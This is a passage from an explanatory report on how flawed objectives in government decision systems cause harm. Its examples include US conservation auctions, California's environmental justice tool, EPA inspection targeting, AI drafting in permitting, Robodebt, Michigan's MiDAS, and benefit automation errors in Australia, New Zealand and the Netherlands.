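Every factor in the index describes the land, the planting or the price, so the index doesn't account for what the farmer would have done without a contract. Economists call a contract additional if it changes what happens on the land. A contract on a field too poor to be worth ploughing may not be additional, because USDA may be paying rent for grass that would have grown there anyway.

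Aspelund and Russo (2024), in *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, measured this by comparing farmers who scored just above the cut-off with farmers who scored just below it. The two groups are almost alike, and neither can know the cut-off in advance, but only one gets contracts. They used satellite images to see who grew crops after seven auctions between 2009 and 2021. The groups did not differ in cropping before the auctions. Afterwards the winners cropped less land, but the difference was only a quarter of the land they had contracted to retire. Three out of four winners near the cut-off would have left their land uncropped even without the money.

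The average bid was $83 an acre. If only one marginal acre in four is additional, USDA pays about $330 a year for each marginal acre it takes out of farming.

The points for low rent can make this worse. A farmer who expects to leave a field alone gives up little by signing a contract, and can therefore ask for less. Let *B* be the yearly environmental benefit of not farming an acre, *a* the chance that the farmer would leave it unfarmed anyway, and *c* the farmer's cost of accepting a contract. The value of the contract to society is then

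*B*(1 − *a*) − *c*.

Suppose *B* is $100. A field that costs $40 and has a 90% chance of lying idle anyway has a value of −$30. A field that costs $70 and has a 10% chance of lying idle anyway has a value of +$20. Ranking by cost favors the first field, even though only the second has a positive value. Aspelund and Russo found in the real bids that farmers who would have conserved anyway tended to bid lower, even after accounting for the characteristics of their land.

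USDA tries to avoid the problem through its eligibility rules, which generally require that the farmer cropped the land in at least four years of an earlier period. But farmers re-enrolling land from an expired contract are also eligible, and they made up 70% of bidders.

The economists estimate that each existing auction is $126 million better than having no programme, which is 15% of what an ideal choice of land would achieve. Scoring rules that also predict *a*, using information such as soil productivity and the type of planting, would add $284 million per auction. The economists also tested a more sophisticated auction format that would choose land perfectly if every contract were additional. Without *a*, it made society worse off than the existing auction. Similarly, a more powerful model with the wrong target found less tax at the IRS.

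The three-in-four figure applies only to farmers near the cut-off. Some farmers who would have left their land idle anyway may still have improved it because of the contract. Satellites would not detect this, because they can tell crops from grass but not native flowers from a single introduced species. The dollar figures also depend on earlier studies' estimates of what conservation is worth.

### Choosing California's disadvantaged neighbourhoods

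An agency that puts pollution at the centre of its formula still has to combine unlike measures. CalEnviroScreen, a California state agency's tool, ranks about 8,000 census tracts by 21 measures of pollution, health and hardship. The top quarter count as disadvantaged communities. California reserves a quarter of its carbon market proceeds for them, an estimated $525 million in 2021.

Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, recalculated the ranking with other defensible formulas. They varied the health measures, how different measures were put on a common scale, and how they were combined. Across these formulas, 16.1% of all tracts, or roughly 1,300, could gain or lose their designation, which is a large number given that only about 2,000 tracts hold one.

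The choice of scale can matter a lot. Suppose five tracts have pollution readings of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 30. CalEnviroScreen converts readings to percentile ranks, which would place the tracts 20 points apart, even though the last is far more polluted than the rest. A common alternative measures how many standard deviations each reading is from the average. On that scale, the worst tract is 2.3 standard deviations above the next, and the other four are within 0.4 of each other. Switching from percentiles to this scale changed the designation of 5.3% of tracts.

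The ranking was least reliable at the cut-off, the 75th percentile, where it mattered most. A tract there could move across a range of 44 percentile ranks depending on the formula, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th percentile.

In *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (2024), Huynh and colleagues estimate that a designation raised a tract's funding by 104%. For the 2,007 tracts in the funding analysis, this came to $2.08 billion over four years, or about $1 million each. Another 400 tracts would have qualified under the researchers' alternative formula and received an extra $632 million.

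No one can observe a neighbourhood's "true" disadvantage, so it is unclear which formula is right, and each choice favours some group. The tool measures breathing problems by emergency visits for asthma, which may undercount immigrants who use emergency rooms less. Using survey data on chronic lung disease instead would designate more tracts with large foreign-born populations. Adding cancer and kidney disease also seems sensible, since pollution can cause both, but it would make low birthweight count for less. Low birthweight especially affects Black infants, so some tracts with large Black populations would lose their designation. An official could also exploit this freedom deliberately. The researchers found versions of the formula that raised or lowered one political party's share of the designated tracts by more than a third.

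California has partly remedied this by honouring designations under either the current or the previous version of the tool. Huynh and colleagues estimate that this reduces the ranking's sensitivity by about 41%. Adding their own formula as a third would halve the remaining sensitivity and increase the number of designated tracts by 10%. Running another formula costs almost nothing, but it spreads the same funding over more tracts. If $525 million goes to 2,200 tracts instead of 2,000, the average per tract falls from about $262,000 to $239,000.

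### Which polluters to inspect

Inspectors' software can have the wrong objective, even though inspectors have a clearer environmental purpose than most officials. An inspection agency can target the number of polluters that break the rules or the amount they pollute, and the two objectives lead to different results.

More than 300,000 facilities fall under the US Clean Water Act, and regulators inspect fewer than 10% of them a year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring*. The Stanford researchers Hino, Benami and Brooks trained a model on past inspections to predict which facilities would fail. They estimated that inspecting the riskiest facilities could find over seven times as many violations as current practice.

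Under that plan, many facilities would know that no inspector was coming and could pollute freely. When the researchers gave every facility some chance of an inspection and accounted for the states' separate budgets, the gain fell to a factor of two. This lower figure is the better guide to what a real agency could achieve. The model also treated every failed inspection alike. Brooks told Stanford News (2018) that a later version could include more detail on the costs and benefits of different inspections and violations.

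Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021), in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, examined what difference the target makes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set out to halve the share of facilities in "significant noncompliance" with their water permits. A facility can fall into this category if, within two quarters, it exceeds a limit twice by 40% (20% for toxic substances) or four times by any amount. Once a facility is in the category, the size of the excess makes no difference.

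The EPA could therefore meet its goal and leave most of the pollution in place. Among 1,590 facilities with individual permits that reported nitrogen discharges and were in significant noncompliance, one accounted for about 40% of the total excess, while the half closest to their limits accounted for 1.8%. If the EPA brought only that half into compliance, it would halve the number in significant noncompliance but leave about 98% of the excess.

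To compare targets, the researchers built one model to predict whether a facility would be in significant noncompliance and another to predict the size of its excess. The second model's measure divides the percentage excess for each pollutant by that pollutant's threshold and adds up the results, so a facility 80% over for nitrogen and 30% over for lead would score 80/40 + 30/20 = 3.5. Both models used the same data and selected the same number of facilities.

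| | Predicts noncompliance | Predicts the size of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Selected facilities in significant noncompliance | 97% | 87% |
| Average excess at selected facilities (composite measure) | 116 | 210 |
| Average minority share of nearby residents | 16.7% | 19% |
| People per square mile nearby | about 400 | nearly 700 |

As with tax audits, the target closer to the harm has a lower hit rate. An inspection manager who wanted to report as many violators as possible would choose the first model, which finds a little over half as much excess pollution as the second. The first model also selects smaller facilities in more rural, whiter areas. Incomes near the selected facilities are about the same under both targets.

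An administrative boundary had a similar effect. The EPA's goal left out about 38,000 facilities with general permits, each of which covers many similar sites. Whether a sewage plant has a general or an individual permit depends largely on the state. For example, neighbouring Virginia and North Carolina handle them differently. On average, the excluded facilities are in denser areas with more minority residents than the smaller facilities the EPA included. The EPA unintentionally created this disparity when it defined which facilities the goal covered, before any model ran.

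The predicted excess is still only a proxy for harm. A facility 50% over its nitrogen limit scores the same whether it discharges into a dying river or a healthy one, and the measure relies on self-reported data from facilities.

Field results suggest that better targeting can help the environment without costing more. EPA staff doubted a model for choosing hazardous-waste inspections, so researchers proposed testing its choices against the staff's. According to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab, which developed the model, inspections chosen by the model found 82% more serious violators at no extra cost. Efficiency and environmental protection improved together because the agency was already trying to catch serious violators.

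### AI in environmental review

Most government projects have a goal other than protecting the environment, such as building a road or supplying power. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes up for this by requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. If an agency automates this review and measures only its speed, environmental effects can be left out again.

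The most prominent tool is PermitAI, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing for the Department of Energy. It can search old environmental reviews, sort public comments and draft sections of new reviews. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting. Public Oversight Must Keep Up* lists roads, mines, factories, power plants and data centres among the projects PermitAI is meant to serve. The centre, a campaign group, welcomes the search tools but wants more public oversight. PermitAI doesn't grant permits, but its drafts can influence which effects an official considers.

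Other agencies are experimenting too. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* mentions the Air Force and the federal Permitting Council. Minnesota has a project to speed up environmental permits, and California has one for rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires.

The main published measure of success is drafting time. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes a test the laboratory ran with OpenAI, in which AI agents drafted parts of environmental impact statements, the longest kind of review. According to the Department of Energy, 19 experts found that the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time.

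This saving is modest and applies only to drafting. If drafting takes eight months of a two-year review, cutting that time by 15% would save about five weeks, or 5% of the total, provided nothing else delayed the review. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the finished review. A quick, fluent draft can still fail to mention that a road would cut across a migration route. To measure quality, an agency would have to record how often its experts found false statements or missing effects in the drafts, and later compare the predicted effects with what happened after construction.

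Environmental professionals have been more cautious than the tools' developers. Slides from a 2026 conference of NAEP, their American association, classify drafting full sections and automating conclusions as "frivolous" uses of AI. The slides classify formatting documents and summarising large datasets as acceptable if someone checks the result. A 2025 workshop report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory lists inconsistent data, long documents and accountability for AI's mistakes among the obstacles to using AI.

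Confirmed AI errors in environmental reviews are hard to find, which could mean that they are rare or that few people have looked, though opponents of projects have a strong incentive to look. Beveridge & Diamond gives an example from outside environmental review, in which commenters suggested that the Trump administration's "Make America Healthy Again" report contained errors that probably came from AI. Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, asks whether reviews written by AI can withstand a legal challenge at all.

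### When delay harms the environment

The case for faster review is partly environmental, because a railway or solar farm brings no benefit while its permit is pending. In 2025 the Supreme Court, the Trump administration and members of both parties in Congress acted to cut back environmental review. In *The Price of Speed*, Xuereb (2026) criticizes these cuts but accepts that they grew partly out of good-faith calls to build housing and public transport faster.

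An agency can count the harm from delay in the same way as any other omitted value. Suppose a solar farm would prevent 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If AI speeds up the review so that the farm opens a month earlier, the farm prevents about 16,700 more tonnes, worth about $1.7 million at an assumed $100 a tonne. Suppose also that the faster review is more likely to miss a threat to a wetland, and that losing the wetland would do $50 million of damage. The time saved is worth the risk only if the faster review raises the chance of missing the threat by less than about 3.3 percentage points.

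The environmental effect of saving time depends on the project. Saving a month on a coal mine, for example, brings its pollution forward. PermitAI's list includes projects where speed helps the environment and projects where it does harm, so the tool's average effect depends on what agencies use it for and which projects were waiting mainly for paperwork. Neither can be learned from drafting time. The delay argument is therefore a better reason to measure the environmental effect of delay for each project than to make speed an objective in its own right.

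### The energy and water that the systems use

Automated systems also affect the environment directly, through the electricity and water that data centres use, and the burden falls on the places that host them. In April 2026, Orange County, North Carolina, imposed a one-year moratorium on data centres. *EJAI* (2026), a paper on using AI to help communities examine such projects, cites the decision.

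For most of the systems discussed so far, the direct footprint is probably small. A formula that ranks 100-acre fields needs very little computing. Language models need more, but a rough calculation suggests that their decisions affect emissions more than their electricity use does. Suppose drafting an environmental review takes 50,000 requests to a model at two watt-hours each. That is 100 kilowatt-hours, or about 40 kilograms of carbon dioxide on a fairly typical grid. In the solar example, opening one day earlier would prevent more than 500 tonnes. Even if the model used a hundred times more electricity than assumed, the timing and quality of the decision would matter far more.

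A system with a small total environmental impact can still cause local problems, particularly through its water use, because taking a litre of water does more harm in a dry county than in a wet one. An agency that rents computing from a supplier rarely knows which county the water comes from.

Business cases seem to count an automated system's environmental footprint only indirectly, if at all. The supplier's bill includes the cost of its electricity and water, but not the damage from emissions or a falling water table. The savings DWP and HMRC reported don't list either kind of damage separately. The British Green Book's rules on climate and the environment should cover such effects when they are significant, but officials can't apply the rules without figures from the supplier. Canada's federal rules on automated decisions address harm to ecosystems from the decision itself, rather than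 from the resources used to make it.

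## How does one wrong rule produce thousands of wrong decisions?

An objective can do harm through what it includes as well as what it leaves out. If one of its rules is wrong, software applies the mistake to every case the rule covers until somebody changes the rule.

In the invented permit office, the software always refuses works on small plots, although the statute only says that the office "may" refuse them. Suppose 300 owners of small plots apply each year and 200 of them deserve a permit. When ten clerks shared the work, one clerk who misread "may" as "must" wrongly refused about 20 people a year, but the software, which decides every application, wrongly refuses all 200.

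The clerk's mistake was also easier to notice. A refused owner could find out that another clerk had given the neighbour a permit for the same kind of shed, and ask why. A clerk who thought a refusal absurd could ring the applicant or take the file to a supervisor. Once software refuses everyone with a small plot, applicants can't point to a different decision in a similar case, and no one in the office looks at individual cases.

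The number of wrong decisions is

cases per month × share the rule gets wrong × months until someone stops it.

For the county, that is 25 × ⅔ × 36 = 600 after three years. Automation tends to raise the first number, because each decision costs less and the agency can pursue cases it used to leave alone. The harm can grow faster than the count, since people who wrongly lose money may borrow, fall behind on rent, or throw away the payslips that would have cleared them.

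Automation can also shift the burden of proof. If software raises a debt and the citizen has to disprove it, the agency does little more than send a letter, while the citizen may spend days searching for documents. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 mistaken demands and 300 people manage to disprove theirs. The other 700 debts stand, and the agency records them as money recovered.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

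Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid benefits through a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. Officials had long compared benefit records with tax records and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but staff had investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither* reports that staff had also looked for confirmation from other sources before telling anyone to repay. The automated system could send about 20,000 letters a week.

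The rule behind the letters used average income as a proxy for actual income. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, up to a year. The department spread the total evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit. Peter Whiteford, who examined the method for the royal commission on Robodebt, explained in The Conversation that this assumes stable earnings all year. Many benefit recipients don't work standard full-time hours, and students' working patterns rarely match the tax year.

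In an invented example, a person earns 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the other 13. The benefit is 600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above 150.

| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | 2,000 | 0 |
| Benefit paid, correctly | 0 | 600 |
| Income after averaging | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due on the average | No benefit paid, so no recalculation | 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 175 |
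| False debt | 0 | 425 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to 5,525. The person reported every dollar and owes nothing.

Averaging gives some people the correct total. If someone on the benefit all year earns 800 one fortnight and 1,200 the next, the correct payments are 275 and 75, or 350 in total. Using the average income of 1,000 gives two payments of 175, also 350 in total. The error appears when income moves outside the range in which the benefit falls steadily as income rises, here 150 to 1,350, or when the person was on the benefit for only part of the year. It therefore most affected people who went in and out of work, who are among the main people an unemployment benefit is meant to help.

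The same averaging rule was also a poor way to catch people who cheated, because it can miss much of a real overpayment. Someone who receives the benefit all year and hides earnings of 1,000 in each of six fortnights is overpaid by 2,550. Averaging spreads the hidden 6,000 over 26 fortnights, about 231 in each, and produces a debt of only 1,050.

The letters asked people to check, confirm or update their income. If they didn't supply better evidence, the department could use the average. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that some people had to prove their entitlement to benefits from up to seven years earlier, and that if people did not respond, the department passed their cases to outside debt collectors. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) adds that the government took some of the money from people's tax refunds.

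The department ran a two-stage pilot in 2015, although the MIT Sloan Management Review article suggests that a pilot would have exposed the harmful proxy. If a pilot's success is measured by the number of debts raised, each false debt counts as a success, so the pilot is useful only if somebody also compares a sample of the debts with payslips. The article also suggests that civil servants should regularly check a share of the demands, which is closer to what was missing.

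### What the royal commission found

In August 2022, the Australian government established a royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry. It heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, averaging as the scheme used it was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

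The inquiry also heard that bureaucrats had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality (The New Daily, 2023). The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that officials continued the scheme knowing it was unlawful. In a passage quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the commission called automation's removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. It also linked the scheme to at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

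Counts of the people affected vary because they measure different things. The government said in 2020 that it would repay 470,000 wrongly issued debts, and some people had more than one. The New Daily counted 381,000 people from whom the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million. Others received a demand but never paid. Estimates of the total number of people affected range from about 450,000 in The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) to more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

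Some of these people had been overpaid. The Federal Court's notice has a category for people whose debts, when officials recalculated them without relying only on averages, equalled or exceeded what the government had taken. Averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt even when the person had been overpaid. Because officials had not checked, they could not tell these people apart from those who owed nothing.

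### The bill for Robodebt

In September 2019 the government reported that it had spent A$606 million on the scheme and recovered A$785 million, an apparent gain of A$179 million. Two months later it conceded in the Federal Court that debts based on averages were unlawful, and in 2020 it promised refunds.

The court approved a settlement of the first class action in 2021. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, and to stop pursuing invalid debts. That is less than A$300 for each of the roughly 400,000 people who shared it. The royal commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had lacked, and two claimants applied in 2024 to reopen the settlement. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Rowland announced this second settlement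 in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, calling it potentially the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The court approved it on 23 June 2026.

About 125,000 people have registered. The claimants' representatives proposed to set aside A$71.25 million for the company that funded the case and A$200,000 for the lead claimants, which would leave an average of about A$3,200 per person registered. Most would choose a fixed payment, probably between A$350 and A$1,750 based on the proposed ranges. People who can prove greater harm may ask for an individual assessment, capped at A$20,000 for distress that followed a financial loss and A$50,000 for personal injury.

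News reports put the total cost at A$2.4 billion, but according to The Independent, A$1.76 billion of that is debts the government cancelled or refunded. It had no right to that money, so giving it up was not a new cost. The new costs are the A$112 million, the A$475 million, and up to A$73.5 million for legal fees and administration, or about A$660 million in total. With the A$606 million spent on running the scheme, the government's own outlay was nearly A$1.3 billion, in return for whatever part of the A$785 million it was entitled to keep. These figures exclude the time people spent searching for old payslips and any harm for which no one claims compensation.

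### MiDAS and the finding of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency made a different mistake by basing findings of fraud on mismatches between two records. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared information from jobless claimants with information from employers.

Under Michigan law, fraud requires intent. A claimant who makes an honest mistake generally has to repay the overpayment, while one who lies must also pay a penalty, which at the time was usually four times the overpayment. With that penalty, a claimant who was overpaid $1,000 would owe $5,000 before interest.

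Averaging also caused some of the mismatches here. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and according to claimants who later sued, the software spread them evenly over the weeks. For example, a woman earns $650 a week for six weeks, loses her job and truthfully reports no earnings for the remaining seven. Her employer reports $3,900 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $300 a week, including the weeks for which she reported nothing.

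The agency then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply. If none came, the system could treat this as evidence that the claimant had lied and record fraud without an official looking at the case. The agency then collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

When the agency reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings, it reversed 93%. By August 2017 it had reviewed 40,195 and reversed about 85%, or some 34,000. The 93% figure is better known, but it covers little more than half of these cases. A reversal removed only the finding of fraud. Some of these claimants had still been overpaid by mistake and owed the excess without the penalty.

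The agency also reviewed 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. That is about half the automated error rate, but still very high for accusations of fraud. The software may have sent staff harder or easier cases, so comparing the two rates doesn't show exactly how much human review reduced errors. The state stopped making fraud findings by software alone in 2015, after claimants' lawyers had gone to court, and in 2022 agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

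### When the law changes and the code does not

Checking payslips would have shown at any time that Robodebt's rule was wrong. By contrast, the rule that automatically cancelled Australian jobseekers' payments was lawful until April 2022, when Parliament let officials choose whether to cancel them.

Under this system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers who miss compulsory tasks without a valid reason collect demerits. Once they have enough demerits, the next failure costs them one week's payment, and a second costs them two weeks' payment. A third cancels the payment, and they must wait four weeks and reapply.

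In the process the Commonwealth Ombudsman describes, an official still decided whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse. If not, the official recorded the failure and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. The new law also required officials to consider whether cancellation was the right response to that person's failure. Parliament's explanatory papers gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. The process had no step for making this judgment, and officials did not make it.

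The department responsible had drafted the amendment itself. Its policy team assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording would do. The department told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, so it had planned no changes. Its quality checks did not find the problem. The department had reason to be wary, because in April 2020 its IT staff had discovered an earlier error that kept an estimated 1,165 jobseekers in the penalty stage for too long.

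Press figures for the unlawful cancellations differ. Information Age reports 1,009, the sum of the Ombudsman's two counts, 964 and 45. IDM reports 9,642, apparently because it read the footnote number 2 after 964 in the Ombudsman's text as a fourth digit.

Some of the 964 might have lost their payments even if an official had asked the new question, and it is impossible to know how many. But the harm to each person could be severe. The main jobseeker payment is usually between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, already below the A$978 that the Ombudsman cites as the poverty line for a single adult. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* quotes the Ombudsman's finding that the department appeared to have passed the risk of these decisions to jobseekers.

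### When the statute is wrong

In New Zealand, the code followed a law that contained a mistake. Under the Mandatory Reviews Act 2025, people receiving certain benefits must confirm their circumstances every year or have their payments suspended. The checks began in March 2026 and should eventually cover about 330,000 people a year.

The government never meant them to affect pensioners' Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating and doesn't depend on income. But nobody wrote the exemption into the Act. A pensioner who missed the deadline to confirm a disability allowance, for example, could therefore lose the winter payment too. The Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) counts 16,270 people affected. (Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* prints 16,720, which looks like two swapped digits.)

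Finding this error required comparing the Act with its purpose, not the software with the Act. When staff raised the error, colleagues told them that the system was working as intended under the legislation, a reply the official review called "technically correct".

Ministers at first disagreed about the cause. The Otago Daily Times' *'Unacceptable'* reports that the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, blamed an IT problem, while the social development minister, Louise Upston, blamed an omission in the policy. The review supports Upston, and an IT fix alone would not have changed the Act. The opposition blamed the government for rushing the bill through Parliament, but Upston replied in the Otago Daily Times' *'I accept responsibility'* that officials had left the exemption out well before the bill reached Parliament.

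The same checks caused a second, different failure. The ministry had expected a third of those who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but around 80% did, and more people than expected replied on paper. Staff fell behind, and the system in effect treated unprocessed replies as if they had never been sent. It suspended the main benefits of 2,460 people and the supplementary payments of 11,990 before anyone had processed their replies.

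*Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up*, in the Otago Daily Times, describes Tom Evison, 84, who suffered both failures. He handed in his documents a week before the deadline, but his disability allowance stopped because staff had not processed them. His winter payment stopped because the Act lacked the exemption. His fortnightly income fell by about NZ$200, which he called "a week's groceries". The ministry repaid him the following week.

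The rule stopped benefits when no reply had been processed, without requiring proof that the person had failed to reply. Two thousand benefits were wrongly stopped, and requiring that proof would have reduced the number.

### All-or-nothing recovery in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a risk-scoring model for years to select claims for checking. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. If officials found a missing document or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, a separate rule allowed them to reclaim the whole year's benefit.

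Suppose two families each receive €10,000 and fall €200 short on their own contribution. The model selects one family, which has to repay all €10,000, while the other keeps the full amount. A proportionate recovery rule would have spared families from financial ruin, whereas a fairer score would only have changed which families faced it. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until 2019. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

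### How long the errors lasted

| | Wrong decisions | How long the error lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 470,000 debts | Over four years | Tribunal appeals, then a test case in the Federal Court |
| MiDAS | About 34,000 automated fraud findings | Nearly two years | Claimants and their lawyers challenged it |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | 964 cancellations, and 45 under another section | 27 months for the 964 | The department discovered it, but not through its quality checks |
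| New Zealand's winter payments | 16,270 people | About 15 weeks from the first warning | Staff and clients kept raising it |

Dividing these figures by the months each error lasted gives about 9,000 wrong decisions a month under Robodebt, 4,600 in New Zealand, 1,500 in Michigan and 36 under the Targeted Compliance Framework. New Zealand's error produced wrong decisions at about half Robodebt's rate but did far less damage, partly because it lasted weeks rather than years and partly because the amounts were smaller. The ministry put the largest winter payment arrears at about NZ$301.

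Thirty-six cancellations a month in a caseload of around 700,000 would hardly show in any total, which may help explain why the jobseeker error survived for so long. But high volume alone doesn't get an error noticed, as Robodebt shows.

Much of the delay in correcting the rule came after someone had noticed the problem. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. Each decision settled one person's debt but did not bind the department in the next case, so the department could lose repeatedly without changing its rule.

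New Zealand had a milder version of this problem. A staff member raised a concern about the winter payments on 30 April 2026, but senior leaders did not hear of the problem until 13 August. Meanwhile, the ministry treated the complaints as individual concerns and missed the pattern. Such patterns are easy to miss when complaints are spread across offices. If 60 people complain about the same rule at 40 offices, most offices receive only one or two of the complaints. A central record of which rule each complaint concerned would show all 60 complaints together.

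### Do people make fewer mistakes, or just different ones?

Officials can also repeat one mistake thousands of times, especially if they all work from the same manual. HMRC staff suspended Child Benefit by hand. In Michigan, 44% of the reviewed fraud findings were wrong even with human involvement. In New Zealand, a backlog caused by understaffing stopped payments to 14,450 people, nearly as many as the faulty Act did.

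Centralising a rule does not necessarily raise the expected number of errors. Suppose 100 offices each handle 100 cases a year, and each office has a 5% chance of misreading a new law. On average, five offices misread it and 500 cases go wrong. If one program handles all 10,000 cases and its programmer has the same 5% chance of misreading the law, the average is also 500. But there is now a 95% chance that no cases go wrong and a 5% chance that all 10,000 do.

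A single program therefore replaces frequent small failures with rare large ones. Whether that is better depends on how easily errors can be found, corrected and prevented. With 100 offices, the errors of five stand out against the 95 that read the law correctly, but someone has to find and retrain each of the five. A single program has no correct office to be compared with, but one change to it corrects all future cases. An agency can also afford to spend far more on checking one rule than on checking each of 100 readings of it. If this lowers the risk of a misreading from 5% to 1%, the average number of wrong cases falls to 100. The argument for automation is strong only if the agency spends the money on checking.

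In New Zealand, the same ministry had both types of failure under the same Act in the same months, which allows an unusually direct comparison. By mid-August, within days of its leaders learning about the missing exemption, the ministry had counted 14,862 people affected, a number it later raised by 9%. Upston said those people received their money within 48 hours. For the staff backlog, the ministry at first could not say how many people had lost payments or for how long, because the information was in individual files, the Otago Daily Times reported. It eventually had to go through 51,000 files one by one.

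One wrong rule can be much easier to correct than many separate failures. The advantage is greatest when every victim suffered the same simple loss, such as a missed payment of known size, and the agency is willing to admit the error. Robodebt also had a single rule, and a minister could have stopped it at any time with one instruction. But by the time the government stopped it, the rule had caused losses that differed from person to person and that no program could calculate.

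According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, Gordon Legal, the law firm running the scheme, expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. The government is also changing the law to stop compensation from counting as income and reducing people's benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. For people who ask for an individual assessment, Gordon Legal expects payments to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government conceded that the debts were unlawful.

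## Can human reviewers make up for a poor specification?

Critics of automated decisions often ask for an official to review each case before the software's result takes effect. A reviewer can make up for a poor specification if she knows a fact that the objective leaves out, notices that it matters and has the power to act on it.

In the invented permit office, the software refuses 1,300 applications a year, 600 of them wrongly. Suppose a planner who knows the district spends half an hour on each refusal and telephones the applicant, at a cost of £20 a case, or £26,000 a year. She reverses 70% of the wrongful refusals (420) and, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones (70). At the earlier estimate of £1,000 for each wrongful refusal, the 420 corrections save £420,000.

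If she instead has three minutes per case and sees only the form that the software used, she has nothing to check the score against, so she nearly always agrees with it. If she reverses 5% of the wrongful refusals, 30 people benefit, yet the county can truthfully announce that an official reviews every refusal. Neither version of her review helps the stream, because she never sees the approvals.

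### Why reviewers go along with the software

The simplest limit on human review is time. Careful checks take staff time, which costs money on every case, so agencies are tempted to drop them, as HMRC did when it moved its payroll check to the end of the process.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it in the Netherlands by giving people the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In experiments with 605 and 904 participants, they did not find that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. But in the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. This pattern did not recur in a third experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants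 shortly after the childcare benefits affair, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert.

Reviewers can also trust a system too little, like the caseworkers who largely ignored software that suggested employment programmes. A reviewer is useful only if she departs from the software's result more often when it is wrong than when it is right, which she can't do if she always or never agrees with it.

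Some reviewers cannot depart from the software's decision at all. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, the software for Australian jobseekers had no step for the choice that the law gave officials about cancelling payments, and the error came to light only when outside lawyers noticed it in September 2023 while advising on something else. In Australia's system for aged care at home, the software has an override button, but the law forbids staff to use it to change a person's level of funding.

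### How answers become a level of home care

Since November 2025, the Australian government has used software called the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much it will pay towards an older person's care at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) explains how an algorithm then turns them into a result, using three kinds of information:

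- what the person can do, such as walking, bathing, cooking and managing money
- how far other help already meets the person's needs
- "compounding" factors that make a case more complex, such as poor eyesight, incontinence, mental illness or the lack of a carer

Each person is found ineligible, placed in a basic home support programme, or assigned one of the eight levels of Support at Home. The levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and a one-level mistake gives a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 too much or too little, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A second algorithm decides how urgently each person needs the money, which affects how long they wait for it.

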